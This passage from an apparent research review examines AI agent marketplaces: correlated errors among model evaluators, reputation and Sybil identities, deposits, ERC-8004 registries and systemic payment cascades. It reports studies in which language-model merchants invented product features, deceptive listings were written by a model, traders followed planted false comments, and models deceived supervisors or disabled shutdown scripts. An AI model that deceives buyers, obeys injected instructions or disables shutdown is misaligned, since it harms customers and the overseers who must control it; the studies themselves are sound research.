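*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026), a working paper by the founder of a compliance firm, reviews the evidence on errors that AI models share. Goel and colleagues (2025) compared nine models acting as judges and found that they tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, though this does not measure how many errors the judges missed. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were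 both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

Newer work suggests that mixing models doesn't fully solve the problem. Bauer reports that Kuai and colleagues (2026) found hidden dependencies among 18 models from six families, which they trace to shared training data and to models learning from one another's output. But models aren't interchangeable. Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested fifty models on six prediction tasks and place the current situation somewhere between uniformity and real variety.

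Sun and colleagues tested models directly as evaluators. The models judged 120 chatbot answers without seeing the helpfulness ratings that people had already given. Of those answers, 48 had scored well and 72 had not.

| Evaluator | Poor answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

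The models that approved fewer poor answers also rejected more good ones. In an escrow, the buyer pays for any poor answer that is approved, and an honest seller goes unpaid when a good answer is rejected. When the researchers passed the evaluators' decisions through the ERC-8183 contract, all 3,840 settlements followed those decisions, including the wrong ones.

Adding a second model helped very little. The researchers paired Qwen3.5 9B with Gemma 4 E4B, a model from another company, and required both to approve. The number of poor answers approved fell only from 19 to 17. Gemma voted against none of the 19, and the two were blocked only because it gave no usable answer. Shared errors may not fully explain this, because five of the small models tested approved more than half of the poor answers on their own, and two lenient judges will often agree by chance. With a third model and a majority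 vote, the number of poor answers approved rose to 34.

The value of a larger committee depends on how closely its members' errors are correlated. If n evaluators are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the committee is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent evaluators. With ρ = 0.5, seven evaluators are worth 1.75 independent ones, and no committee, however large, is worth more than two. What happens when thousands of deals rely on the same evaluator is a matter of systemic risk.

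Shared errors also weaken liability. Bauer argues that a seller's promised compensation covers a buyer's losses on average only if it equals the loss divided by the probability that the buyer can prove the failure. If the buyer can prove 85% of failures, a $100 loss requires a promise of about $118. If the buyer checks with a model that shares 40% of the seller's blind spots, that probability drops to 51% and the promise must rise to about $196. A small vendor may not have that much, and a court may refuse to enforce compensation so far above the loss. These percentages are illustrations, not estimates.

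### Where checking is cheap and exact

None of this applies when a simple program can check the work. A compiler either accepts a piece of code or doesn't, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, however someone found it. Bauer adds reconciliation, such as matching a list of payments against a bank statement. To check a sorted list, a buyer only has to confirm that the items are in order and none is missing, which is less work than sorting them. In such cases, the buyer doesn't need to know whether the seller is honest or which model it uses.

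The check covers only what the parties wrote down. Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing, and a valid proof may prove a slightly different theorem from the one the buyer needed. Paying for passing tests also gives the seller a reason to write code that passes them, even if it doesn't do what the buyer needs.

A buyer can sometimes partly check a credence good. If a tenth of the prices in the consultancy's file are invented, and the research agent compares 20 randomly chosen hours with the grid operator's own records, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one fake. If only one price in a hundred is invented, the chance is 18%. But if each lookup costs a cent, 20 of them cost four times as much as the file.

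### Does it pay to sell work that nobody can verify?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this difference in cost. A task is worth automating when an agent can do it for less than a human's wage. Checking the result is worthwhile only if it costs less than a set budget, and the cost of checking is

expert's wage × time until mistakes show / expert's experience

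A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to reveal itself. Catalini and colleagues expect computing power to keep making automation cheaper, while checking still depends on scarce human experts. More tasks would then enter what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where agents can do the work cheaply but checking it costs too much. They argue that firms will still use agents for these tasks, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the harm.

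This argument is right about sellers. In the model of safety effort described earlier, a seller earns nothing extra for careful work if buyers never notice it. In the repair market with no rule, an expert who charges 7 for a big problem makes 5 by undertreating it and 1 by treating it honestly.

Whether such selling is profitable also depends on whether buyers take part, and the experiments disagree on whether they do. In the single-round markets with no rule, selfish AI experts sold nothing to AI consumers, but nearly half of the human consumers in Erlei's experiment bought from them. Over 16 rounds, GPT consumers bought from selfish GPT experts that undertreated almost every big problem. When the consumers could recognise individual experts, the four of them together earned $55 on average, compared with the $102 they would have had by staying out of the market. The experts earned $100.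 Catalini and colleagues' prediction therefore holds only if buyers risk being cheated and keep buying after they lose money. Current models can behave this way, but the firms that use them may notice the losses and stop.

The theory probably also overstates the damage, because it counts unverified work as adding nothing to useful output. In the repair market, cheap, unverified treatment at a price of 3 still solves half the problems, and everyone together earns 12, compared with 6.4 if all consumers stay out. Unverified work can be worth buying if the price reflects the risk. It becomes a loss to society when buyers overestimate its value or when it harms people outside the deal.

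Catalini and colleagues largely assume the widening gap between what agents can do and what people can check. In their model, more computing power makes every task cheaper to automate but doesn't make checking faster. Once a machine can perform a check, they reclassify it as ordinary production, so verification remains human by definition. They also consider using AI to check AI, and expect correlated errors to create false confidence. Tests by Sun and colleagues lend this some support, but Catalini and colleagues assume the size of the effect in their model. As evidence for the gap, they cite experiments in which models deceived supervisors or disabled shutdown scripts. These experiments show that agents can pursue a measured goal in unwanted ways, but not that firms profit from selling work they can't check.

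Catalini and colleagues also expect an opposing effect, in which firms that can guarantee results gain an advantage as unguaranteed work becomes cheap. In Erlei's experiment with visible objectives, the experts who could show that their models weren't selfish won the customers, which fits this prediction. For a five-cent file, though, a buyer would pay at most a few cents extra for a guarantee, so the proof would have to cost the vendor less than that.

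## Can reputation discipline an agent that can change its identity?

Checking a vendor's past ratings is easier than demanding proof of quality. The research agent could look them up before paying its five cents and avoid any vendor that had sold bad files. But ratings keep vendors honest only if bad ratings stay with the vendors who earned them. Klein and Leffler assumed they do, but a software agent can change its name in seconds.

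### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, when users of internet forums and auction sites had begun to escape bad reputations by registering under new names. In their model, players from a large group meet in random pairs each period. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 2 while the partner loses 1, and two players who cheat each other earn nothing. Everyone can see each name's past actions, but anyone can take a new name for free.

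If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous period, and cheating would not benefit the cheater. This arrangement fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can return as a newcomer and everyone cooperates with newcomers.

The remedy is for veterans to cheat newcomers some of the time, which newcomers put up with until they become veterans one period later. Suppose that a tenth of the players leave each period and newcomers replace them. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 and has a 90% chance of staying to return under a new name. If veterans cheat newcomers with probability q, a newcomer loses an average of 1.9 × q per period. The expected loss from returning as a newcomer cancels the gain from cheating when 0.9 × 1.9 × q reaches 1, so veterans have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time.

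These dues waste about 5% of what the group could earn, or 11% if a fifth of the players leave each period. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes. Distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when names are free, and it hurts honest newcomers too. The early losses that new sellers must accept in Shapiro's model are dues of this kind.

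### How a good reputation can tempt a seller

A player in this model always gains the same amount by cheating, but a seller with a better reputation can usually gain more because customers trust it with more money. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) build a model around this fact in *Tempting the Agent*.

They describe a seller's reputation by its level (how good the ratings are) and its maturity (how much evidence supports them). Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business the seller attracts. In the numerical examples, volume is the square root of level times maturity, so a seller with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum volume.

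Each period, the seller can either work honestly and collect a fee on its volume, or steal a share of the money customers have entrusted to it and pay to restart with almost no reputation. A better reputation increases the future fees the seller would lose by stealing, but it also increases the amount it can steal.

One remedy is staking and slashing, in which the seller posts a deposit and loses it if someone establishes misconduct. Let v be the volume, θ the share of it that the seller can steal, f the fee per unit of volume and R the cost of restarting. Let s be the deposit per unit of volume and a the cost of tying up one unit of capital. In a single period,

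theft earns (θ − s) × v − R

honest work earns (f − a × s) × v

Theft doesn't pay if honest work earns at least as much. Dividing by v and collecting the terms in s gives

s ≥ (θ − f − R/v) / (1 − a)

Suppose the volume is 1, the seller can steal half of it, the fee is 0.05, restarting costs 0.1, and capital costs 0.03 per unit. The required deposit is then (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1) / 0.97, or about 36% of volume.

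The restart cost matters most for small sellers. A seller with a volume of 0.2 could steal 0.1 but would spend all of it on restarting, so it needs no deposit. If restarting were free, every seller would need a deposit of 46%. The formula leaves out the cost of doing the work well. If that cost were 0.02, the deposit for a volume of 1 would rise to 38%.

Gatta and colleagues assume that a seller that steals always loses its deposit. If buyers could prove only half of all thefts, the seller would expect to lose only half its deposit, and the required deposit would rise to 0.35 / (0.5 − 0.03), or 74% of volume. If buyers could prove fewer than 38% of thefts, the required deposit would exceed the whole volume. Deposits are therefore a poor safeguard for credence goods, whose buyers can rarely prove theft.

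### What future business adds

The one-period calculation leaves out the fees an honest seller will earn later. If a dollar earned next period is worth β today, a fee of 0.05 in this and every later period is worth 0.05 / (1 − β). The table applies this formula to the example, assuming that an honest seller's volume stays at 1. It omits the small income a thief would earn under its new identity.

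| Value today of a dollar earned next period | Fees from staying honest | Theft minus restart cost | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the one-period case) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 50 cents | 0.10 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 80 cents | 0.25 | 0.40 | 18% |
| 95 cents | 1.00 | 0.40 | None |

A patient seller needs no deposit to stay honest, but an impatient one may become more dangerous as its reputation grows. When a dollar next period is worth 80 cents and there is no deposit, a seller with a volume below 0.4 stays honest because restarting would cost too much, while one with a larger volume takes the money. Gatta and colleagues prove that when reputations change slowly and there is no deposit, a better reputation increases the temptation to cheat if θ is greater than f / (1 − β). In the example, this happens whenever a dollar next period is worth less than 90 cents. When reputations change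 quickly, the effect can differ between sellers.

Frequent sales therefore favour honesty here, as they do in Klein and Leffler's model. But sellers in Gatta and colleagues' model can steal only what they handle in one period. An agent that collected a month of prepaid orders before vanishing would have far more to gain.

How a market treats a thief that keeps its name also matters. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically, theft was generally profitable in fewer situations if the seller had to start over than if it could continue under its old name with a lower rating. A marketplace that averages one theft into a long record of good reviews lets the thief keep most of its good reputation.

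### What deposits cost honest sellers

In the one-period example, an honest seller that posts the 36% deposit pays 0.03 × 0.36 to tie up the money, more than a fifth of its fee. If its cost of capital were 0.05 instead of 0.03, it would pay over a third. Small entrants usually pay more to borrow than large firms, so the same rule would probably cost them a larger share of their income.

Requiring deposits may also lead honest sellers to do worse work. Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the required deposit never increases a seller's effort and may reduce it, because each extra customer brings in less profit and a better reputation is worth less. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft. Paying interest on deposits would also reduce their cost.

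A flat entry fee would be harder on small sellers than a deposit that grows with volume. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a market with poor and rich players, where money matters a hundredth as much to the rich. A fee high enough to keep the rich players honest would be more than ten times what a poor player could earn in a lifetime of cooperation, so the poor players would stay away. A lower fee would let them in, but the rich players could then cheat and pay again for a new identity.

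### One owner behind nine sellers

An owner that can replace an identity can also run several at once. Identities that one party secretly controls are called Sybil identities. Karten and colleagues built a "Lemon Market" to test whether buyers could cope with them.

Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive party controlled none, three, six or nine of the sellers and had a language model write their listings in different styles so that the sellers looked unrelated. All its cars were in poor condition and worth $5,000 each, but the listings described them as better. An honest seller's car in mint condition cost at least $42,500.

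Each buyer saw up to five listings at a time, each with a description, a price and the seller's rating. After a purchase, the buyer learned the car's true condition and could vote on whether the description had been accurate. The rating was the share of positive votes among the last ten. When a fraudulent seller's rating fell below 30%, its controller replaced it with a new identity that started at 80%. A newcomer therefore began with a better rating than an established seller with three negative votes in its last ten, instead of having to earn trust first.

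Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times with each of three buyer models. When three of the twelve sellers were fraudulent, those three took less than 5% of revenue. When nine were fraudulent, they took 10% to 17%, a small share for three quarters of the sellers, and Gemini 3 Flash let through less fraud than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. But buyers also turned down more listings, and their attempted purchases fell from about ten per round to six, so much of the harm was lost honest sales. Some of this drop was unavoidable because only three honest sellers remained.

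Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while fraudulent sellers' ratings fell to between 40% and 50%, but buyers didn't use the difference consistently. Karten and colleagues then told Gemini buyers to be sceptical. These buyers compared each price with the usual range for the claimed condition, checked the rating against the description and looked for patterns across listings. With six fraudulent sellers, the instructions cut the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30% and barely affected trade. Buyers, who had been losing a lot of money overall, came close to breaking even.

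Training a small model as a sceptical buyer raised its detection rate for fraudulent sellers only from 88% to 92%, and the rate moved between 87% and 95% along the way. The model also bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time. Such caution protects the buyer's money, but if every buyer behaved this way, a new honest seller would struggle to build a record.

### Penalties when the platform can't see the truth

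Every vote in the Lemon Market came from a buyer who had learned the truth. A real platform gets complaints from some of the buyers who were misled and from a few who weren't. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* proposes a way to set penalties from complaints alone. Each round, a seller's reputation falls by

c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ)

where reputation runs from 0 to 1. There is no penalty if the complaint rate is below τ, a forgiveness band that protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The platform can estimate τ from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as honest sellers are the largest group. The constant c sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. Buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie leads to fewer complaints.

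In the experiments, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6. A seller with a complaint rate of 7%, which is below τ, loses nothing. At a rate of 17.5%, a seller with the best possible reputation loses 0.46 × c and one with the worst loses 0.1 × c. The platform can't measure how much less closely buyers examine trusted sellers, so λ rests on an assumption.

The researchers tested the rule on merchants from real product catalogues, with 30 merchants per market, five rounds and 30 repetitions. Language models wrote the listings after seeing only some of each product's true features. The incentive to invent the rest was strong, because four buyer models chose a listing with invented features over an honest one at least 80% of the time.

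Honest sellers kept all their sales under the new rule, compared with 89% without the forgiveness band and 96% under a standard formula that averages a seller's whole history. The rule also gave consumers the best overall result with all four merchant models, partly because merchants that kept lying lost reputation and sold less.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when the program added a note after each fall in their rating, telling them that their last change was hurting them and that they should reverse it. If they had no memory of the note, they began inventing features again once their rating recovered. When they remembered it, the invented share of their added claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

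The researchers attribute this to self-interest, because merchants that could lie without losing reputation never stopped lying. But those merchants also never received the note, so the experiment can't show whether the others were protecting their sales or following an instruction to undo their last change. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may connect a falling rating with their own lies without the note. If they don't, someone has to add it, and a vendor that profits from lying has little reason to add it.

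Merchants that tried to lie just enough to stay within the forgiveness band misjudged it and lost reputation. A perfectly calculating liar would do better, but it would harm only 2.3% of buyers, or 8.8% if only three in ten misled buyers complained. The rule fails when lies cause hardly more complaints than honest listings do, as may happen with a file that contains a few invented electricity prices. The experiment also kept every merchant under one name, so a merchant with a ruined rating could not start again under a new name.

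### What the ERC-8004 registries record

Agents already have a public system for names and ratings. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for Ethereum, and it went live there in January 2026. The design has three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with its name, description and the addresses of its services. It also records a wallet for payments.
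- The Reputation Registry stores scores from clients, with optional labels for what they measure. A client can attach further details and proof of payment but doesn't have to.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks, for example by someone who runs the job again. As of mid-May 2026, it was not yet in use on the main blockchains.

A later draft on Ethereum's site acknowledges that Sybil identities can still inflate the reputations of fake agents. Its drafters expect other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, and they leave staking and slashing to other systems.

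Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

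The flags come from signs of coordination, so they don't prove that one person controlled a given group of reviewers. Even so, faking a reputation is easy. The registry blocks ratings from an agent's owner, but the owner can get around this by using a wallet not linked to the agent. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. Costs this low would bring R close to zero in the deposit formula.

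A single false review can make an agent appear trustworthy. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting payments to unknown agents, reports that one top score lifts the typical rated agent above 90, a plausible threshold for trust. A buyer's agent that pays anyone above that threshold could lose any amount, because the score doesn't limit the payment.

The proposal instead uses a network in which agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another. A fraudster can create a thousand identities that vouch for each other, but this doesn't increase the trust that honest agents have extended to the group. How much the fraudster can take therefore depends on how many honest agents it can win over.

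### Why a lasting address is not an accountable owner

An ERC-8004 token can last as long as the blockchain, and nobody can erase its history. But its owner can stop using it and register another, or sell it along with its ratings to someone who did nothing to earn them. Gatta and colleagues distinguish between a protocol identity, which shows that the same token is involved each time, and an economic identity, which ties the token to someone who can be made to pay. The registry provides only the protocol identity. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), who propose a new identity system in *TessIndex*, similarly argue that current systems can't trace an agent's authority back to the human who gave it.

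Some owners already hold large numbers of tokens. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets that own agents hold 58.5% of the agents, according to Xiong and colleagues, and a single transaction registered 182. Much of this may be legitimate, since a company can have good reasons to run hundreds of agents. But a buyer that sees only the tokens can't tell such a company from a fraudster with spare identities.

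Friedman and Resnick proposed a solution that doesn't require people to reveal who they are. A trusted intermediary certifies only one pseudonym per person in each market. The person creates the pseudonym and sends it in a form that the intermediary can sign without reading, much like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary knows that the person has a pseudonym but not which one. Other players cooperate with certified newcomers and refuse to cooperate with anyone uncertified, so honest newcomers owe no dues or entry fee.

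In a market of agents, the certificate would have to belong to the person or firm that owns them, and misconduct by one agent would have to count against all the owner's other agents. A firm is harder to hold to one identity than a person, because its owners can dissolve it and set up another. Whether the certificate identifies anyone who can pay for the damage therefore depends on the laws for registering and insuring agents' owners.

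## How could failures in single transactions become systemic?

Ratings, deposits and escrow deal with one bad seller at a time. If a vendor sells the consultancy a file of invented electricity prices, the consultancy loses five cents and perhaps a client, and the rest of the market is unaffected. The failure becomes systemic if a thousand other agents accept the same file that morning. It can also spread if other agents use the mistaken results in their work, or if the mistake sets off further reactions or disables a service that everyone uses.

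### When many agents make the same mistake

Suppose a thousand firms each run a buying agent, and one agent's monthly losses vary with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $1. If the agents' errors are independent, good months at some firms offset bad months at others, and the average loss per firm has a spread of only 3 cents. If each pair of agents has a correlation of r, the spread of the average for n agents is

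spread for one agent × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

At r = 0.2, the thousand agents have a spread of 45 cents, which is 45% of a single agent's. Adding more agents would shrink only the second term, so even a million would have a spread of about 45 cents.

To survive a month two standard deviations worse than average, an insurer that covered all thousand firms would need about $63 in reserve if the firms' errors were independent and about $896 if they were correlated at r = 0.2.

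Real models often make the same errors. The 60% agreement between wrong models mentioned earlier comes from a test of 71 models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also examined 349 models on about 12,000 questions, most of which had ten possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. If everyone in a market upgrades to a better model, there may therefore be fewer errors, but a larger share of them may be made by many models at once.

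The same researchers simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview, whereas independent random rankings would have shut out 0.3%. Some of them may have been poorly suited to the job. But if most models misread a data vendor's listing, the vendor could lose every customer in the same way.

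These agreement rates aren't correlations, so they can't be used directly in the formula. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured r in simulated betting markets, where agents bet on which of two answers was true. Ten copies of a small Llama model had a correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, a difference small enough to be chance. Using 40 copies didn't help. The correlation between different small models was lower, at 0.40.

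Training on human preferences, a standard step in making a model helpful, raised the correlation in one model family from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which may make the models look more alike than they would when buying data.

Correlations between better-known models can be even higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes all the errors in the same direction, even if each model reasoned well. The correlations therefore overstate how far the models share mistakes, but firms that bet on the forecasts would still lose money on the same day.

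Average correlations between models can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), about two and a half times as often as the correlations between pairs would predict. A few wrong entries in the answer key could explain part of this excess. But *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found a similar pattern in the card game Hanabi, where three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged a teammate together 1.66 times as often as the model's accuracy and the difficulty of the case would predict. Two weaker models showed no such excess.

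### A simulated market with a false rumour

The effect of shared errors on a market depends on whether the agents' common judgement is right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, using agents that traded a single financial asset.

Ross and colleagues first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the asset's true value, so they removed the part of each trade explained by this gap and compared the remainders. These were correlated across models, more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. The researchers estimate that averaging any number of such models could not bring the variance below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for one model. At least 69% of a single model's risk, measured by standard deviation, would therefore remain.

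The link with capability is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six of them. The remainders also aren't necessarily errors, because two good traders may respond similarly to a trend or an analyst's opinion.

Ross and colleagues then built a market that ran for 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, while the rest were copies of one language model that received a noisy signal of the true value. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it. With all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders, because the copies traded alike and in the right direction.

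In the last experiment, every agent also read eight comments per round claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. With a price of 100 and a signal of 120, an agent should buy, but one that believes the comments will put the value between 92 and 96 and sell. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. With neutral comments, every order had moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, 68% of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

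The experiment shows how badly shared false information can distort a market, but it provides little evidence on whether a mix of models would have helped, because each market used only one. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether agents would follow them. Each setting ran only three times, and three models are too few to show that greater capability made the damage worse.

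The equivalent for data purchases would be a false correction in a file that every research agent reads. Agents running on different models might all apply it, just as different newspapers can print the same faulty wire report.

### Errors that travel along a chain of purchases

One purchase often depends on another. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes an agent that buys market data from a second agent and analysis from a third, pays another service to carry out a trade, and stores the records with yet another. Each of these agents and services may rely on a model provider, a wallet operator and a cloud company.

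Small error rates add up over a chain of steps. If ten steps each go wrong 2% of the time and any error spoils the result, the chain succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If a second agent checks every step, it might catch 90% of the errors when it is independent of the first, but only half as many when it shares the first agent's blind spots.

| Check at each step | Error rate left per step | Chains that succeed | Chains that fail |
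|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 82% | 18% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 0.2% | 98% | 2% |
| Catches 45% of errors | 1.1% | 90% | 10% |

Halving the catch rate leaves five times as many failed chains. The earlier tests suggest that such blind spots are common in language models used as evaluators.

The calculation treats errors at different steps as independent. If all ten agents run on one model, their errors will tend to fall in the same chains, so more chains may finish without an error. But chains run by unrelated firms will also tend to fail together.

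Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed errors through a chain of four agents that researched, analysed, wrote and reviewed financial reports. They changed 346 figures after the first step. In one example, they changed Boeing's cost of goods from the true $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculated a growth rate from the false figure, the writer attributed the growth to supply problems, and the reviewer approved the report because it was internally consistent.

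With no checks, 61% of the false figures remained at the end. A program that compared figures with the source documents after every step cut this to 16%. The first of its three checks caught 75% of the errors, and all three together caught 77%. The reports became somewhat less coherent, largely because later agents often left a gap where the program had removed a wrong number.

Singh and Pawar also report that a single check at the end hardly helped, with 58% of errors surviving. Their design didn't let that check correct anything, so a separate test is a better guide. In it, a similar program detected 92% of the errors after the first step and 67% after the last. Checking early is still better, but a late check could catch many errors if someone acted on the result. Both programs had the correct figures to compare against, which the buyer of a five-cent file usually doesn't have.

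How agents pass work to one another also affects how errors spread. In the chains tested in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a planted error spread one agent at a time. An agent connected to several others was more likely to adopt the error, because hearing the same claim from different sources made it more persuasive. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared teams with the same computing budget on an index of error amplification, where a single agent scores 1. Agents working separately scored 17.2, and a team with a central coordinator scored 4.4. A market of strangers has no coordinator, and each seller keeps its payment even if a later step shows that the work was worthless.

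### Reactions that trigger more reactions

Agents also respond to what other agents do. If a vendor's server fails, its customers' agents may all move to a second vendor, whose server then fails under the load. Suppose that each failure causes m others on average. One initial failure then leads to a total of

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

The total is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9 and 20 when m is 0.95. At m = 1 the sum has no limit, and the failures stop only when there are no agents left to affect. A small rise in m therefore does much more harm when m is already close to 1 than when it is low.

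*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses a more detailed model of this kind, called a Hawkes process. Each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, and the strength of this effect can differ between groups. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, and their monograph is preliminary.

The groups matter because a cascade can cross from one to another. Suppose that each failure at a buyer's agent causes, on average, 0.6 failures among other buyers and 0.3 among sellers, and that each failure at a seller's agent causes 0.6 among other sellers and 0.3 among buyers. Someone who watches only the buyers will expect one failure to lead to a total of 2.5, including the first. With both groups included, each failure causes 0.9 others and the total is 10.

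Nagaraj and Lee add that agents may imitate one another more under stress. An agent that can't tell which price file is accurate might buy whichever one the others are buying. A value of m measured on a quiet day would then be too low for a day of stress.

The monograph's most ambitious result is that monitoring and emergency intervention can't reduce the risk of irreversible harm, and only measures taken in advance can. This result assumes that no review can stop an irreversible action in time. Blockchain payments are irreversible, but the assumption would not hold if a rule held large payments for approval before the wallet signed them. The monograph's numbers are illustrative, and it calls calibrating them to real data the central open problem.

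Nobody seems to have measured m for a market of paying agents, but the vending emails described earlier allow a rough guess for bad conduct. If a rival's misaligned email really adds five or six percentage points to the chance that each of the next five replies is misaligned, one bad email leads to about 0.3 more, for a total of about 1.4 including the first. Bad conduct would fade quickly at that rate.

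Financial markets have seen much stronger feedback. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. At the lowest point, they had lost nearly $1 trillion in market value. Ross and colleagues cite the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules moving together, but the US regulators' report points at least as much to a feedback loop. A fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a pace of 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

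Each program did roughly what its owner had asked, and no language model was involved. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades at the most extreme prices, which they could not have done if the trades had been x402 payments.

### One facilitator, one stablecoin, one moment

A failure in a shared service can also affect all its users at once, even if the agents make no mistakes. In x402, the most obvious example is the facilitator, which checks payments and submits them to the blockchain. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Coinbase handled 77 million of the roughly 120 million transactions up to December 2025. Of about 54,000 sellers' servers, only 7% had used more than one facilitator.

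The largest facilitator handled 64% of payments on Base and 68% on Solana when counted by operator. This concentration is easy to overlook because the facilitators on Base use 129 blockchain addresses. Ling and colleagues found that nine of these addresses had almost identical shares, between 3.24% and 3.26% each, which suggests that one operator was spreading its traffic evenly across them.

Wang and colleagues also tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of x402 transactions. Each broke at least one of eight security rules. The operators acknowledged the problems and introduced fixes, but the result shows how a single flaw could reach thousands of sellers. A faulty facilitator might refuse valid payments or report an unpaid order as paid. It can't take more from buyers than they have signed for, which limits the harm. Sellers can also change facilitators, though probably not within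 minutes of a failure.

Stablecoin use is even more concentrated. In Harvey's count, USDC accounts for 98.6% of x402 payments by number, not value, and the count leaves out everything agents buy by card. The census by Ling and colleagues can't confirm this share, because they identified payments on Base by a record that the USDC contract creates, which excluded other tokens.

USDC lost its dollar peg in March 2023, falling below 90 cents after Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of the coin's reserves were at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just collapsed. It recovered within days, after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. If this happened again, vendors' agents might raise their prices or refuse the coin, and buyers' agents might rush to exchange it. Each sale would push the price down and could trigger more sales.

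A backup may not help if it depends on the same company as the service it replaces. According to Harvey, Coinbase and the payment company Stripe each operate in five of the six layers of the agent payment business. A vendor that switches facilitators could still rely on Coinbase's blockchain, and its customers could still rely on Coinbase's wallets. Model providers pose a similar problem. Davidovic and Tourpe describe most of the AI supply chain, from data centres to applications, as highly concentrated.

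Their note for the IMF also considers what happens if agents pay at the same time. Suppose each bank in a payment system sends and receives 100 million dollars a day. If the payments go out in ten equal rounds, a bank can use the money from one round to fund the next and needs only 10 million to start. If every agent picks the same minute because its model predicts the lowest fees then, each bank needs the full 100 million before any money comes in. Payments may then stall even though every bank is solvent and every payment is authorised. Delaying a payment for human approval can also cause trouble, because another bank is expecting the money.

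### Who causes the risk and who pays for it

Davidovic and Tourpe classify eleven risks of agentic payments by asking whose actions cause them, who bears the cost and whether a market failure justifies intervention. Four of the eleven bear directly on failures that spread:

| Risk | Whose actions cause it | Who bears the cost | Market failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents time or route payments alike | Firms whose agents share models and goals | Payment systems, payment firms, users whose payments fail | Nobody coordinates the agents, and the harm is systemic |
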